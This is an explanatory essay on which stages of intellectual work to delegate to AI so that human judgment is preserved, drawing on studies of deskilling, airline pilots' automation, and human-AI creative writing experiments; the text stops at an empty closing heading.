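# Which Stages of Work to Delegate to AI if Human Judgment Is to Last

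## The four stages, and how a loss of judgment is measured

Delegating intellectual work to AI means handing part of a task to an AI system, usually a large language model (a program that learns from text and can write, answer questions and produce code), while a person does the rest. Most such work passes through four stages. Research is finding, reading and combining what others have established. Ideation is producing and outlining candidate ideas or plans. Execution is carrying out the plan by drafting the text, writing the code or solving the problem. Evaluation is judging the result, finding its errors and deciding whether to accept it. Current systems can take over any of these stages, so users have to choose which to delegate, and that choice may affect what they can later do alone. Psychologists, engineers, economists and medical educators have studied this effect, often using different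 terms for it.

### A policy memo in four stages

Suppose an analyst in a city transport department has a week to write a memo on whether the city should make its buses free. She needs ridership figures, the budget, and evaluations from cities that stopped charging fares. If she delegates this research, she gets a summary, and her memo will probably leave out any study that the summary leaves out.

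The next stage is ideation, in which the analyst lists the options. The city could make buses free for everyone, only for under-eighteens, or only off-peak, or it could keep the fare and spend the money on more frequent service. If she delegates ideation, she may choose well, but only from the options the system lists. If she delegates execution instead, she chooses more frequent service herself, hands over her notes and outline, and gets back four pages of prose with a cost table. If she delegates evaluation, she asks the system whether the costs add up and whether the recommendation follows from the evidence, and sends the memo if the answer is yes.

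People often delegate several stages at once. Someone who types "write me a memo on free buses" hands over the first three. The boundaries between stages are also blurry. In *Writing Is Not Thinking*, the economist Fourie (2026) counts seven tasks within scholarly writing, and he distinguishes putting a settled account into grammatical sentences from putting a vague problem into words for the first time. The first is execution and the second is closer to ideation, although both look like typing. An analyst who writes "free fares would raise ridership because" and cannot finish the sentence has found a gap in her plan while drafting.

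Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) drew a similar division for automation in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, which offers designers a way to decide which functions to automate and to what extent. Their four functions are acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Acquisition and analysis together correspond to research in the memo, and carrying out the action corresponds to execution. Choosing includes ideation and some of evaluation. The match is poorest at the end of the process, because somebody has to judge the memo after it has been drafted, so evaluation needs its own stage.

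Human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning have since agreed with Kaber that such models, which are based on human information processing, may fail to describe what operators do in complex systems. The caution also applies to writing memos, since an analyst may go back to her sources halfway through a paragraph. The four stages are useful for recording what she handed over, but they poorly describe the order in which she thinks.

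### Three outcomes and their measures

"Losing judgment" can mean several things. Skill retention is whether the analyst can still write such a memo, or do any one stage of it, without AI. Independent judgment is whether she holds a view on free buses that she formed from the evidence herself. Error detection is whether she notices when the AI's output is wrong. A person can keep one of these and lose another. For example, a senior analyst who could write the whole memo unaided may still miss a wrong cost figure in the AI's draft when she is tired.

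The quality of the memo she writes with the AI measures none of the three, because the memo is a joint product. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, describe what could happen if researchers gave a good AI assistant to some learners and not to others. The assisted group would improve quickly and pull ahead. If the assistant were then taken away, that group might do worse than the learners who never had it, and the earlier scores would not have predicted this.

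Bastani and colleagues observed this pattern in a field experiment, discussed by Fourie, with almost a thousand secondary-school mathematics students. An ordinary version of the language model GPT-4 raised performance by 48 percent while students had access to it. After access ended, those students scored 17 percent below students who had never used it. A tutoring version that withheld direct answers raised assisted performance by 127 percent and largely avoided the later loss. Assisted scores alone would not have revealed the loss, because they rose with both versions.

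People's own impressions are also a poor guide to whether they are losing skill. A surgeon who stops operating knows she is out of practice, but Macnamara and colleagues point out that one who keeps operating successfully with an AI assistant gets no such signal, even if she is exercising less of her own skill.

Measuring skill retention therefore requires an unaided test, which shows what a person can do once the AI is removed. The test needs a comparison group that did the same work without AI, to separate the AI's effect from that of ordinary practice or forgetting. Fourie also suggests using new problems and waiting before testing, since a person may remember a recent answer without being able to work out a new one.

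To measure independent judgment, researchers can record a person's answer before she sees the AI's and check whether she changes it. They can also compare people who commit to an answer first (human-first) with people who see the AI's answer first (AI-first). Good advice should change people's minds, so the most informative cases are those in which the person was right and the AI was wrong. *Beyond Time Saved*, an article on evaluating AI-written clinical notes, cites a study of prescribing in which clinicians overrode their own correct judgments in about 5 percent of cases when they received erroneous automated advice. Researchers who collected only the final prescriptions could not have distinguished these cases from ones in which the clinician was wrong from the start.

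To measure error detection, experimenters plant errors in AI output and see whether people catch them. Suppose the memo contains ten figures and two are false. A reader who flags all ten catches as many errors as one who flags only the false two, but only the second reader can tell true figures from false ones. The catch rate therefore means little without the rate at which people reject correct output. Participants who suspect planted errors may also read more carefully than they would at work, so a poor result is more informative than a good one.

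All three measures concern individuals. Researchers can detect homogenization, in which people's work grows more alike when they use the same AI, only by comparing the work of many people.

### Offloading, deskilling, anchoring and automation bias

Cognitive offloading is handing mental work to a tool, as when the analyst lets a spreadsheet add up the cost of lost fares. It is often sensible. In *A metacognitive approach to learning and performance in human-AI interaction*, Fan, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue that it can help learning when people use the freed effort to compare claims or check assumptions. They worry about people who also hand over the planning and monitoring of their own work, which they call metacognitive offloading. In their example, a learner who has AI plan an essay, supply the evidence and assess the draft may finish faster and score higher without a matching gain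 in knowledge.

Deskilling is the loss of a skill a person once had. *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems* (Crowston and Bolici, 2025) describes a company whose accountants relied on highly automated software until they could no longer perform one accounting process without it. This loss of skill caused disruption when a less automated system replaced the software.

Failed skill formation differs from deskilling because the person never acquires the skill. Macnamara and colleagues give the example of a radiology trainee who always reads images with AI and may not develop as keen an eye as one who trained without it. Medical writers call this "never-skilling", and *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* adds "mis-skilling", in which a clinician adopts the AI's errors as her own. Deskilling can be measured as a fall from a person's own earlier score, but a trainee has no earlier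 score, so failed formation can be measured only by comparison with trainees who learned without the tool.

Anchoring is the pull of a first answer, idea or draft on the judgments that follow it. If the analyst first reads an AI estimate that free buses would cost 12 million a year, her own estimate will tend to be closer to 12 million than if she had first read 20 million. Fourie extends the idea to whole drafts. In his model, the quality an author perceives in an alternative is its true quality, plus a bonus for resembling the first draft, plus random error. If the bonus is large, writing more alternatives does not solve the problem, because she ranks them all with the same bias. This part of his argument is conjecture, since he knows of no study that isolates the bonus.

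Automation bias is accepting a machine's wrong output, or missing what the machine missed, out of deference to it. For example, the analyst works out a cost of 14 million, sees 9 million in the system's table, and deletes her own correct figure. Macnamara and colleagues distinguish this from skill loss, which remains after the machine is taken away, while the bias disappears. So a person can pass an unaided test and still accept errors when using the AI.

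### The common advice and the objection to it

The usual advice to people who work with AI is to delegate execution and keep the judgment. Fourie supplies the arithmetic for it. An author with B hours, who needs d hours to draft a version of her argument and c hours to check it, can examine

n = B / (d + c)

versions. With forty hours, seven to draft and one to check, she examines five. If AI cuts drafting to one hour, she examines twenty. Were drafting free she could examine forty and no more, because checking still takes an hour each. On this account, delegating execution leaves her doing more judging than before. It also removes a cost that falls unfairly: a page that takes a native speaker an hour may take a researcher with equally good evidence three hours in her second language.

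Research outside writing also supports the advice. *Educational strategies for clinical supervision of artificial intelligence use* recommends AI for rote tasks, arguing that a lighter load on working memory helps learners engage with harder tasks. It says the danger lies in offloading clinical reasoning and decisions. Calculators are the most commonly cited precedent. According to *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, fears in the 1960s that calculators would ruin pupils' mathematics proved unfounded because schools protected the core skills and shifted the emphasis to higher-order reasoning, though the article calls the likeness to AI superficial. In the experiment reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, operators doing a control task under changing conditions performed best when the machine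 took over implementation.

They did so only under normal conditions, however. When the automation failed, operators whom it had removed from implementation were worse at recovering. Here the objection begins: people build judgment by doing the work, so nobody can give the work away and keep the judgment for long. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made a version of this argument about industrial automation in 1983. For writing, Fourie takes it from the economist Deirdre McCloskey, who held that authors discover the details of an argument, and often the flaw in its foundations, only by writing it out. He puts the claim into an equation:

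J(next) = (1 − δ) × J(now) + L(g, r, v, f)

J is the author's stock of judgment, and δ is the share that fades through disuse. L is the judgment that practice restores through the author's own first attempts to put ideas into words (g), revision (r), verification against sources (v) and feedback from others (f). If an AI supplies a finished answer first, all four inputs can shrink. The analyst still has to evaluate the next memo, but with less of the judgment that made her good at it.

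Older research on learning gives the objection some support. Fourie cites a meta-analysis of 86 studies in which people who generated material did about 0.40 standard deviations better than people who read it, though most of those tasks tested memory for simple verbal material. The argument is stronger for beginners. Trainee clinicians learn from progressively harder cases under supervision, and *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (2025) warns that a system that consistently provides solutions may deprive them of those cases.

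Much of the disagreement is about g. If the analyst has already worked out why frequent service beats free fares, it is unclear how much practice she loses when AI writes the sentences. Fourie's model leaves open the size and even the direction of that effect.

### When the same tool deskills or upskills

Crowston and Bolici offer a model of why AI helps novices most in some jobs and experts most in others. In the model, a user assesses the task, gives the system an input, assesses the result, then accepts, regenerates or edits it, and completes the task. Expertise may or may not matter at each step. If it matters as much as before, the AI has no effect on skill. If it matters less, novices catch up with experts, which is a levelling effect. If it matters more, the AI multiplies the experts' advantage. Crowston and Bolici expect levelling where the input comes ready-made and the output is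 easy to judge and needs little editing.

A study of 5,179 customer service agents fits the levelling case. The AI system took its input from the customer's chat, and the agent only had to judge whether the suggestion suited the problem. Novice and low-skilled agents resolved 34 percent more issues an hour, while experienced agents gained very little. By contrast, a comparison of 80 medical records coders who had an AI system with 468 who did not found that experienced coders gained most, because they could dismiss unsuitable codes faster. In a third pattern, upskilling, the work left to people demands more skill than before. In one case, an AI made the first screening calls to credit card customers and human agents did the selling. The best agents were 2.8 times as likely as the worst to close a sale.

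Crowston and Bolici class six of the eleven entries in their table of studies as deskilling, four as maintaining skill and one as upskilling. They use "deskilling" to mean that the job now requires less skill, not that a worker has lost a skill. Nearly all of these studies measured performance with the system's help, so the table is better evidence about which jobs still reward expertise than about what happens to experts' own skills. Crowston and Bolici leave open whether novices who use such a system learn to do the task themselves. They also see a problem for employers who automate entry-level work, because new hires will need some other way to gain the expertise to oversee that work.

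## Airline pilots and the skills automation wore down

Industrial plants and airlines needed people who could oversee machines long before offices used AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why such people would be hard to find. She wrote mainly about process plants, where operators monitor continuous industrial processes, and took some examples from the flight deck.

### Bainbridge's argument

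Bainbridge starts with a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators keep whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. They also have to watch the machine and, when it goes wrong, take over or call someone who can.

Taking over an automated process requires skills that operators no longer use. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and the output settles smoothly. Beginners overshoot and correct, so the output swings around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automated process may perform like a beginner. Operators also usually take over because something has gone wrong, which calls for unusual actions and more skill than normal running does.

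Knowledge also fades, because people most easily recall what they use often. Bainbridge argued that operators come to understand a plant only by acting on it and seeing the results. They also need to know the plant's current state. Operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive up to half an hour early to get a feel for the process, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have time for that. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

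Studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. An alarm can monitor the machine instead, but someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Having operators keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a plant uses a computer because it makes decisions better and faster than people, operators also cannot check each decision by working it out themselves. They can only judge whether the result seems acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

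Bainbridge suggested that operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that was impractical, train on a simulator. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she thought the training should teach general strategies. She concluded that operators of the most successful automated systems might need the most training, because they get so little practice on the job. She drew on earlier studies for parts of this argument but did not measure how much skill operators had lost.

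### What airline pilots kept and lost

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA flight simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The seven captains and nine first officers, all volunteers from US airlines, had flown almost 18,000 hours on average. They had spent 73 percent of that time in aircraft with a flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and directs it along a programmed route. A copilot working for the experimenters carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice.

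To test hand-and-eye skills, the experimenters removed automation in steps. Pilots flew with the autopilot, then by hand with a flight director (a display showing which control inputs to make), and then by hand with only the basic instruments. The experimenters counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude.

During arrival and approach, the level of automation made no statistically significant difference to how well pilots controlled the aircraft. With 16 pilots, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. On arrival, pilots missed 4 of 48 assigned speeds with the autopilot and 11 of 48 when flying by hand with the flight director. Control was worse in the missed approach, when a pilot abandons a landing and climbs away. In one of the hand-flown conditions, pilots missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds there.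 Casner and colleagues judged the skills rusty but largely intact, although only two pilots said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off.

The pilots did worse on the thinking tasks. They had to navigate by radio beacons without the flight management computer, a method they had all learned in training but no longer practised. Seven of the 16 misjudged the missed approach point, where they should have abandoned the landing. Six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the permitted minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the whole task without any of the errors the experimenters counted. Nearly all could still operate the radio equipment, but they made mistakes when they did not consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next.

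The experimenters also made instruments fail, after secretly switching off the system that would have warned the pilots.

| Failure | Noticed a problem | Cross-checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter lagged | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their assigned altitude |
| One heading indicator was wrong | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their assigned heading |
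| All airspeed readings were wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% triggered a stall warning |

Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many did not identify the problem in time. The five pilots who never checked the other altimeters all left their altitude. In the airspeed failure, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times.

Attention was the best predictor of who did well. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20 percent of the time when the flight management computer was on and 5 percent when it was off. The more pilots' minds wandered, the more navigation errors they made (a correlation of 0.56) and the more stall warnings they set off (0.76). Pilots who said their airline's regular training covered puzzling instrument readings handled the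 failures no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar faults.

Casner and colleagues conclude that pilots may keep their thinking skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing. The correlation between daydreaming and errors cannot establish this, since a weaker pilot might do more of both. The study also had no earlier scores and no comparison group of pilots who flew without automation, so it could not measure how far anyone's skill had fallen. As evidence of decline, they cite a 1971 experiment in which pilots trained to proficiency and then stopped flying for four months. The pilots' hand-and-eye skills held up well, but their thinking skills deteriorated significantly.

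*Flying the Needles* (2016), a larger study, found more wear in hand-and-eye skills. In it, 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew an approach by hand using basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. The two studies are compatible because Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, while the later study averaged deviations from the approach path.

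### The stage at which automation does most harm

Neither pilot study shows which stage of the work is most harmful to automate. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments comes closer to an answer. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers used the four functions set out by Parasuraman and colleagues, which run from acquiring information to carrying out an action. They ranked a system as more automated if it did more within one function or extended to a later one.

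The results are given as rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. More automation was associated with better routine performance (0.51, from 16 experiments) but worse performance when the automation broke down and people had to take over (−0.34, from nine). People's awareness of the situation also fell (−0.29, from 11), though less consistently, since four experiments found no effect and two found an improvement.

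The harm rose most sharply when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of that boundary, the correlation was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The second figure is less certain because only two of the six measured how people performed after taking over. Most participants across the 18 experiments were students. They also used the automation too briefly to lose an established skill, so their trouble after a breakdown probably came from losing track of what was happening.

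For the analyst writing about free buses, the boundary lies between a system that summarises the evidence and one that recommends a policy. The researchers' explanation is that people keep a better grasp of the situation when they choose actions themselves. They advised designers who worry about breakdowns to keep people involved in both choosing actions and carrying them out. This only partly supports the common advice to delegate execution and keep the judgment. There is little evidence on automating execution alone, because systems that automate a later function usually automate the earlier ones too.

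### What regulators did about manual flying

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates airlines in the United States. Its safety alert *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) reported an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand, for example when workload was low. A second alert, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), was more specific, urging airlines to "permit and encourage" manual flying, at times for an entire departure and arrival. It listed the study by Casner and colleagues as related guidance.

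The alerts were recommendations, but the FAA also made some manual training compulsory. Pilots must now practise skills such as recovering from stalls and flying without reliable airspeed readings. Unreliable airspeed readings led 15 of Casner's 16 pilots to a stall warning. The FAA has not set a minimum amount of manual flying on normal flights. In its 2017 alert, it advises airlines against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them.

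Later guidance put more weight on cognitive skills. In its nonbinding *Flightpath Management* (2022), the FAA linked manual flying errors in abnormal events to weak cognitive skills. It also warned that pilots know many of the standard test exercises so well that the results may not reflect their skill, and recommended adding unexpected scenarios.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been more cautious. Its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) encourages manual practice but asks airlines to assess carefully when pilots may do it on commercial flights. Some European airlines require full automation except at take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude.

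There is little evidence that any of this guidance worked. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, examined the first alert and found that the FAA had not determined whether airlines had increased manual flying and had no way to find out how often pilots flew by hand. Only five of the 19 simulator training plans the auditors reviewed specifically mentioned monitoring, although the FAA estimated that automation was in use for 90 percent of flight time. After the second alert, the FAA planned to survey operators through the research organisation MITRE about what they had changed and what data they had used to judge the effect.

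More recently, a training consultancy surveyed training managers and chief pilots at about two dozen airlines, according to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025). Thirty percent said they knew little about their pilots' manual proficiency. Some comments described pilots who avoided flying by hand because the airline's flight-data monitoring might flag their deviations. The survey was small, but these comments suggest a problem with EASA's advice to use the same monitoring to track the effects of manual flying. An airline that wants its pilots to practise may have to assure them that it will not punish small errors.

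### Where the comparison with office work holds

The comparison holds best for the thinking tasks. An analyst who delegates her memos to AI probably won't forget how to read a budget, just as the pilots had not forgotten how to tune a radio. But she may stop asking which figures the recommendation depends on and what to check next. The AI may also be right so often that she struggles to keep paying attention.

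Pilots have safeguards that the analyst lacks. They follow checklists and charts, fly with a colleague who cross-checks them, and take regular skill tests. Offices rarely test whether analysts can still write a memo without AI, so her skills could decline further before anyone noticed. A pilot's task is also narrower. An aircraft is either at its assigned altitude or not, and an alert sounds if it strays. A poor recommendation on bus fares may go unnoticed, and the analyst has no instrument to check it against.

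In other respects, her position is easier. She seldom has to take over within seconds, and Bainbridge observed that people can solve problems impressively when they are not under time pressure. AI that makes frequent, visible errors might even keep her in practice, as Bainbridge expected frequent alarms to give plant operators experience.

The comparison is weakest for beginners. Casner and colleagues caution that their findings on hand-and-eye skills rest on the assumption that pilots first learned those skills well, and all 16 had practised flying on basic instruments during their early training. A new analyst who uses AI from her first week may have no such foundation. Some proposals would have firms that use AI reserve some tasks for people, which resembles the airlines' manual flying practice, but those tasks would have to teach her the skill rather than maintain it.

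## One person at one stage of a story-writing chain

Automation experiments rarely isolate a single stage of work, but story-writing is easier to divide. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, passed short stories along a chain of AI agents and gave people one role, as planner, writer, reviewer or reviser. They measured how creative the stories were and how much they differed from one another.

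Neither measure captures judgment directly, but how much the stories differ indicates whether people's contributions affected them. If dozens of people work on dozens of stories and the results are as alike as those AI produces by itself, little of what those people thought ended up in the stories.

### How the chains worked

Each chain had six steps: plan, write, review, revise, review again and revise again. At each step, a person or an AI agent read the writing prompt and the output of the previous step, then passed on a contribution. Planning corresponds to ideation, writing to execution and reviewing to evaluation. Revising combines execution and evaluation, because a reviser has to judge the draft and the reviewer's comments before changing anything. The chains had no research stage.

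A different person took each step in the all-human chains, and a separate copy of GPT-4 Turbo, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, took each step in the all-AI chains. Four hybrid arrangements each gave one role to people and the rest to the AI. The amount of human participation varied somewhat across the hybrids, although Li and colleagues describe it as fixed. People took one step per chain if their role was planning or writing, and two if it was reviewing or revising.

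Li and colleagues recruited 333 adults in the United States as contributors and told them not to use AI. They blocked pasting, logged typing, and discarded 40 of 467 stories because they suspected outside help somewhere in the chain. The remaining 427 stories were drafts and revisions from 153 chains, with 23 to 29 chains for each arrangement. Each story responded to one of four prompts. Another 227 people rated the stories' creativity from 1 to 7 without knowing who or what had written them.

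### Measuring diversity

A story can be original while the collection it belongs to is monotonous. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates novelty, or how far one work departs from earlier ones, from diversity, or how much the works in a set differ from each other. AI can raise novelty and lower diversity, as Doshi and Hauser found when they gave writers story ideas from AI.

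To measure diversity, Li and colleagues used text embeddings. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow. Texts with similar meanings get arrows that point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 for arrows pointing the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles. If every arrow has a length of 1, the calculation is simple: multiply the matching numbers and add up the results. A story's diversity score is then

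diversity = 1 − average similarity to the other stories

where the other stories come from the same prompt, the same arrangement and the same point in the chain.

Suppose three chains produce these stories, with only two numbers in each arrow:

- A, (1, 0): a robot wakes in a laboratory.
- B, (0.8, 0.6): a robot wakes on a park bench.
- C, (0, 1): a man sleeps on a park bench.

The similarity of A and B is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8. For A and C it is 0, and for B and C it is 0.6. Story A therefore has an average similarity of 0.4 to the other two and a diversity score of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The diversity scores for B and C are 0.3 and 0.7, so the three stories average 0.53. If the third chain had instead produced another robot story, with the arrow (0.6, 0.8), the average would have fallen to 0.21.

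A single score like this can miss repetition that a reader would notice. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 continue a Kafka story 100 times from the point where a man asks a policeman the way to the station. The policeman told him to take the second left in 50 continuations, and 16 mentioned a bakery. In Kafka's version, the policeman tells him to give up. Xu and colleagues argue that comparing embeddings of whole documents is too coarse to detect repeated plot details. The score can also overstate differences, since rewording a story changes its embedding even if the plot stays the same. For such reasons, *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) uses several measures, some for content and some for style.

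### What each role changed

The all-AI stories were rated more creative than the all-human ones, averaging 5.10 against 4.35, but they were much more alike. For example, two AI chains given the same prompt both produced stories about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter. With that prompt, one human chain produced a hopeful story about an AI awakening, and another produced a story about scientists who are afraid that an AI will awaken.

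The hybrids fell between these extremes:

| Arrangement | Diversity | Change from draft to final version |
|---|---|---|
| All AI | 0.19 | +0.02 |
| People review | 0.21 | Similar to all AI |
| People write | 0.28 | −0.08 |
| People plan | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| People revise | 0.40 | +0.23 |
| All human | 0.53 | −0.11 |

Stories with human reviewers were no more diverse than all-AI stories, to within chance. The other three hybrids were clearly more diverse than all-AI chains, though still well short of all-human ones. The difference between planning and revising was not statistically significant. (One sentence in the paper gives the revisers' 0.40 under the label "Human Review", but the same passage puts reviewers at 0.21, and only the revisers' stories gained enough after the draft to reach 0.40.)

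Human revising seems to have lowered the stories' creativity. The final stories averaged 4.54 for creativity when people revised them, close to the all-human level, and 5.33 when people reviewed them. After correcting for the number of comparisons, however, Li and colleagues found no significant difference in creativity between any two hybrids, or between any hybrid and the all-AI chains. Their conclusion that planning preserves creativity while revising lowers it is therefore less certain than their findings on diversity. With so few chains in each arrangement, they could have missed a real loss from planning or mistaken chance variation for a loss from revising.

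### Why comments changed little and plans lasted

A human reviewer could comment on the text but not edit it. The AI reviser decided which comments to follow, and Li and colleagues report that revisers mostly followed little of the advice. Before the review, the AI had already chosen the plot, first in the plan and again in the draft.

The way the AI revises probably made this worse. Li and colleagues had another model, Grok 4.6, classify what happened to each story element in the all-human and all-AI chains. Paraphrasing made up 44 percent of the AI's operations. People more often removed an element (14 percent) or changed its identity or role (8 percent). An AI reviser told that "the ending is predictable" may return the same ending in different words.

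These reviewers had less power than most editors. The second reviewer saw only the latest version of the story, so nobody could check whether the AI had acted on the first set of comments and send the story back if it hadn't. Comments added little diversity, but a reviewer who adds no new ideas may still catch a false figure. The experiment didn't test this because it contained no planted errors.

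In the first draft, stories the AI wrote from human plans were about as diverse as stories people wrote from AI plans. The AI then reviewed and revised both sets twice, after which the stories from human plans were clearly more diverse. Li and colleagues observed that most elements of a human plan survived the later steps, while the AI changed the wording. A plan determines who the characters are and what goes wrong for them, and rewording leaves those choices in place. Someone writing from an AI plan inherits many of those choices, so more of their contribution may be in the wording, which the AI then changes. This explanation is plausible, but Li and colleagues reported the detailed classification only for the all-human and all-AI chains, so they did not test it fully in the hybrid chains.

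Revisers had the advantage of going last. No AI revised their final version, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of revising from the effect of going last. Revisers also made large changes to the AI's drafts, though a polished draft might be expected to discourage that. Heavy revision does not necessarily make a story worse. In one all-human chain, the draft had strayed from its prompt and described a young man asleep on a bench. The next person turned the scene into an AI's first experience of waking in a body, and the creativity rating rose from 3.75 to 5.75.

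The results suggest that the analyst writing about free buses should put her own view in early. If she tells the system at the start to compare free fares with more frequent service, that comparison will probably survive several rounds of AI editing. If she waits for a finished draft and then comments that it neglects frequency, the system may add a paragraph but leave the recommendation unchanged, and she would have to rewrite it herself.

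### How much diversity is worth

The best role for a person depends on how much diversity matters compared with creativity. Li and colleagues expressed this as a weighted score:

U = u × D + (1 − u) × C

Here D and C are an arrangement's diversity and creativity, each measured in standard deviations above or below the overall average to put them on the same scale. The weight u runs from 0 (only creativity counts) to 1 (only diversity counts).

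Reviewing scored highest when u was below 0.199, planning between 0.199 and 0.502, and revising above that. Writing never scored highest. Planning performs well over a wide range of u, and Li and colleagues describe it as particularly robust, but at equal weights (u = 0.5) it is practically tied with revising. The switching points depend on differences in creativity between the hybrids, none of which was statistically significant.

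Li and colleagues then added the contributors' enjoyment as a third factor. People enjoyed reviewing less than writing, but this changed the ranking of roles only modestly. Writing became the best role only when enjoyment counted for far more than the other two factors. Contributors in every role felt they had made a similar creative contribution, although the reviewers' comments had left the stories about as similar to one another as before.

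No formula can determine the weight. Someone who wants one good story gains nothing if it differs from other people's, but a magazine editor reading hundreds of submissions benefits when they differ from one another. Similarly, a single city may be content with a sound but standard memo on bus fares. If fifty cities all get the same recommendation from the same model, nobody will find out whether another policy would have worked better.

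### Three ways to divide the work in a classroom

Hosanagar and Ahn (2024), in *Designing Human and Generative AI Collaboration*, had already compared divisions of labour in which one person worked on a story from beginning to end. Their participants were 285 students on a course about emerging technologies. On the first day, the students wrote a 1,000-word story without AI. On the second, after some training in prompting, they wrote another with ChatGPT 3.5.

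Hosanagar and Ahn randomly assigned the students to three arrangements for the second story. In "Human Creativity", students thought of and outlined the story themselves, then had ChatGPT draft and edit it. In "Human Confirmation", ChatGPT did everything from the first idea to the final edit. Students wrote the prompts and could reject the results, but they were not allowed to suggest ideas. In "Copilot", students and ChatGPT shared every stage. Two fellow students and two research assistants rated each story from 1 to 7.

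| Arrangement | Similarity of stories | Quality compared with Human Confirmation | Satisfaction compared with Human Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI (first day) | 0.647 | – | – |
| Human Creativity | 0.710 | +0.34 | +0.68 |
| Copilot | 0.743 | +0.32 | +0.58 |
| Human Confirmation | 0.779 | 0 | 0 |

Students who planned their own stories produced the most varied work of the three AI groups. Their stories became more similar after the first day, but only by about half as much as those of the Human Confirmation group. Comparisons with the first day are less secure than those between the three AI groups, because everyone wrote without AI first and the second story could have differed for other reasons.

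Subtracting these figures from 1 does not give diversity scores comparable to Li's, because Hosanagar and Ahn compared each story with the average arrow of the other stories in its group, which gives higher numbers. In the earlier example, story B has an average similarity of 0.70 to A and C, but its similarity to their average arrow is 0.99. The students could also write about anything they liked, while each of Li's comparisons involved stories from a single prompt.

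Even so, the classroom results fit the idea that a human plan preserves variety in plot more than in prose. Hosanagar and Ahn had an AI model assign genres to every story and measured how similar the mix of genres was within each group. With human outlines, genre similarity was 0.533, almost the same as without AI (0.532), although the texts had become more alike. When ChatGPT chose the ideas, genre similarity rose to 0.592. Those students may each have moved further from personal experience, but they moved toward the same genres, writing less young adult fiction and more fantasy, mystery and science fiction.

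The Human Confirmation group's stories were rated lower mainly because they were less interesting and less coherent. Raters found them about as original as the others. The restriction hurt the better writers most, since students who could only accept or reject had little opportunity to use what they knew about writing. Hosanagar and Ahn found that the quality of a student's unaided story barely predicted the quality of the assisted one in that group, whereas stronger writers in the other two groups kept some of their advantage.

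Many of them noticed this, including one who felt "super removed from the content of the story" and was far from proud of the result. This group's satisfaction with the writing process was no higher than on the first day, but satisfaction rose by 0.86 points among students who had planned their own stories. Some of those students also had complaints, including one who could not get ChatGPT to write in the student's own voice. Planning by hand did not clearly take longer. Across the three groups, students reported finishing about 36 percent faster than on the first day, with no significant difference between groups.

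### When choosing between versions helps

Unlike Li's reviewers, the students in the Human Confirmation group could reject a draft and ask for another, but their stories were still the most alike. The replacement for a rejected idea comes from the same model, so selection alone may do little for diversity.

It can do more when there is a definite target. In *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding* (Hu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026), people and AI systems directed GPT-5 as it wrote code to reproduce a picture of an animal. In each round, a selector kept either the latest version or the previous one, and an instructor then described what to change. Independent raters judged how closely the results after 13 to 15 rounds matched the original picture.

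When people both gave the instructions and made the selections, the average rating was 2.70. When people gave the instructions and AI selected, the rating was 2.88, which was not a significant difference. Youngblood and colleagues take this as a sign that people contribute mainly by generating ideas, not evaluating them. But Hu and colleagues also tested the reverse, with AI giving the instructions and people selecting, and the rating was 2.27, compared with 1.68 when AI did both. Human selection therefore helped when the AI's instructions were poor, because a person could undo a change that had made the picture worse.

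The two kinds of result are compatible. A selector who has a target picture can keep the project from drifting away from it. A story has no such target, and choosing between two similar plots does not produce a third. The bus memo resembles both cases, since its cost table can be right or wrong but its list of options can't be checked against a correct answer.

### How far the findings extend

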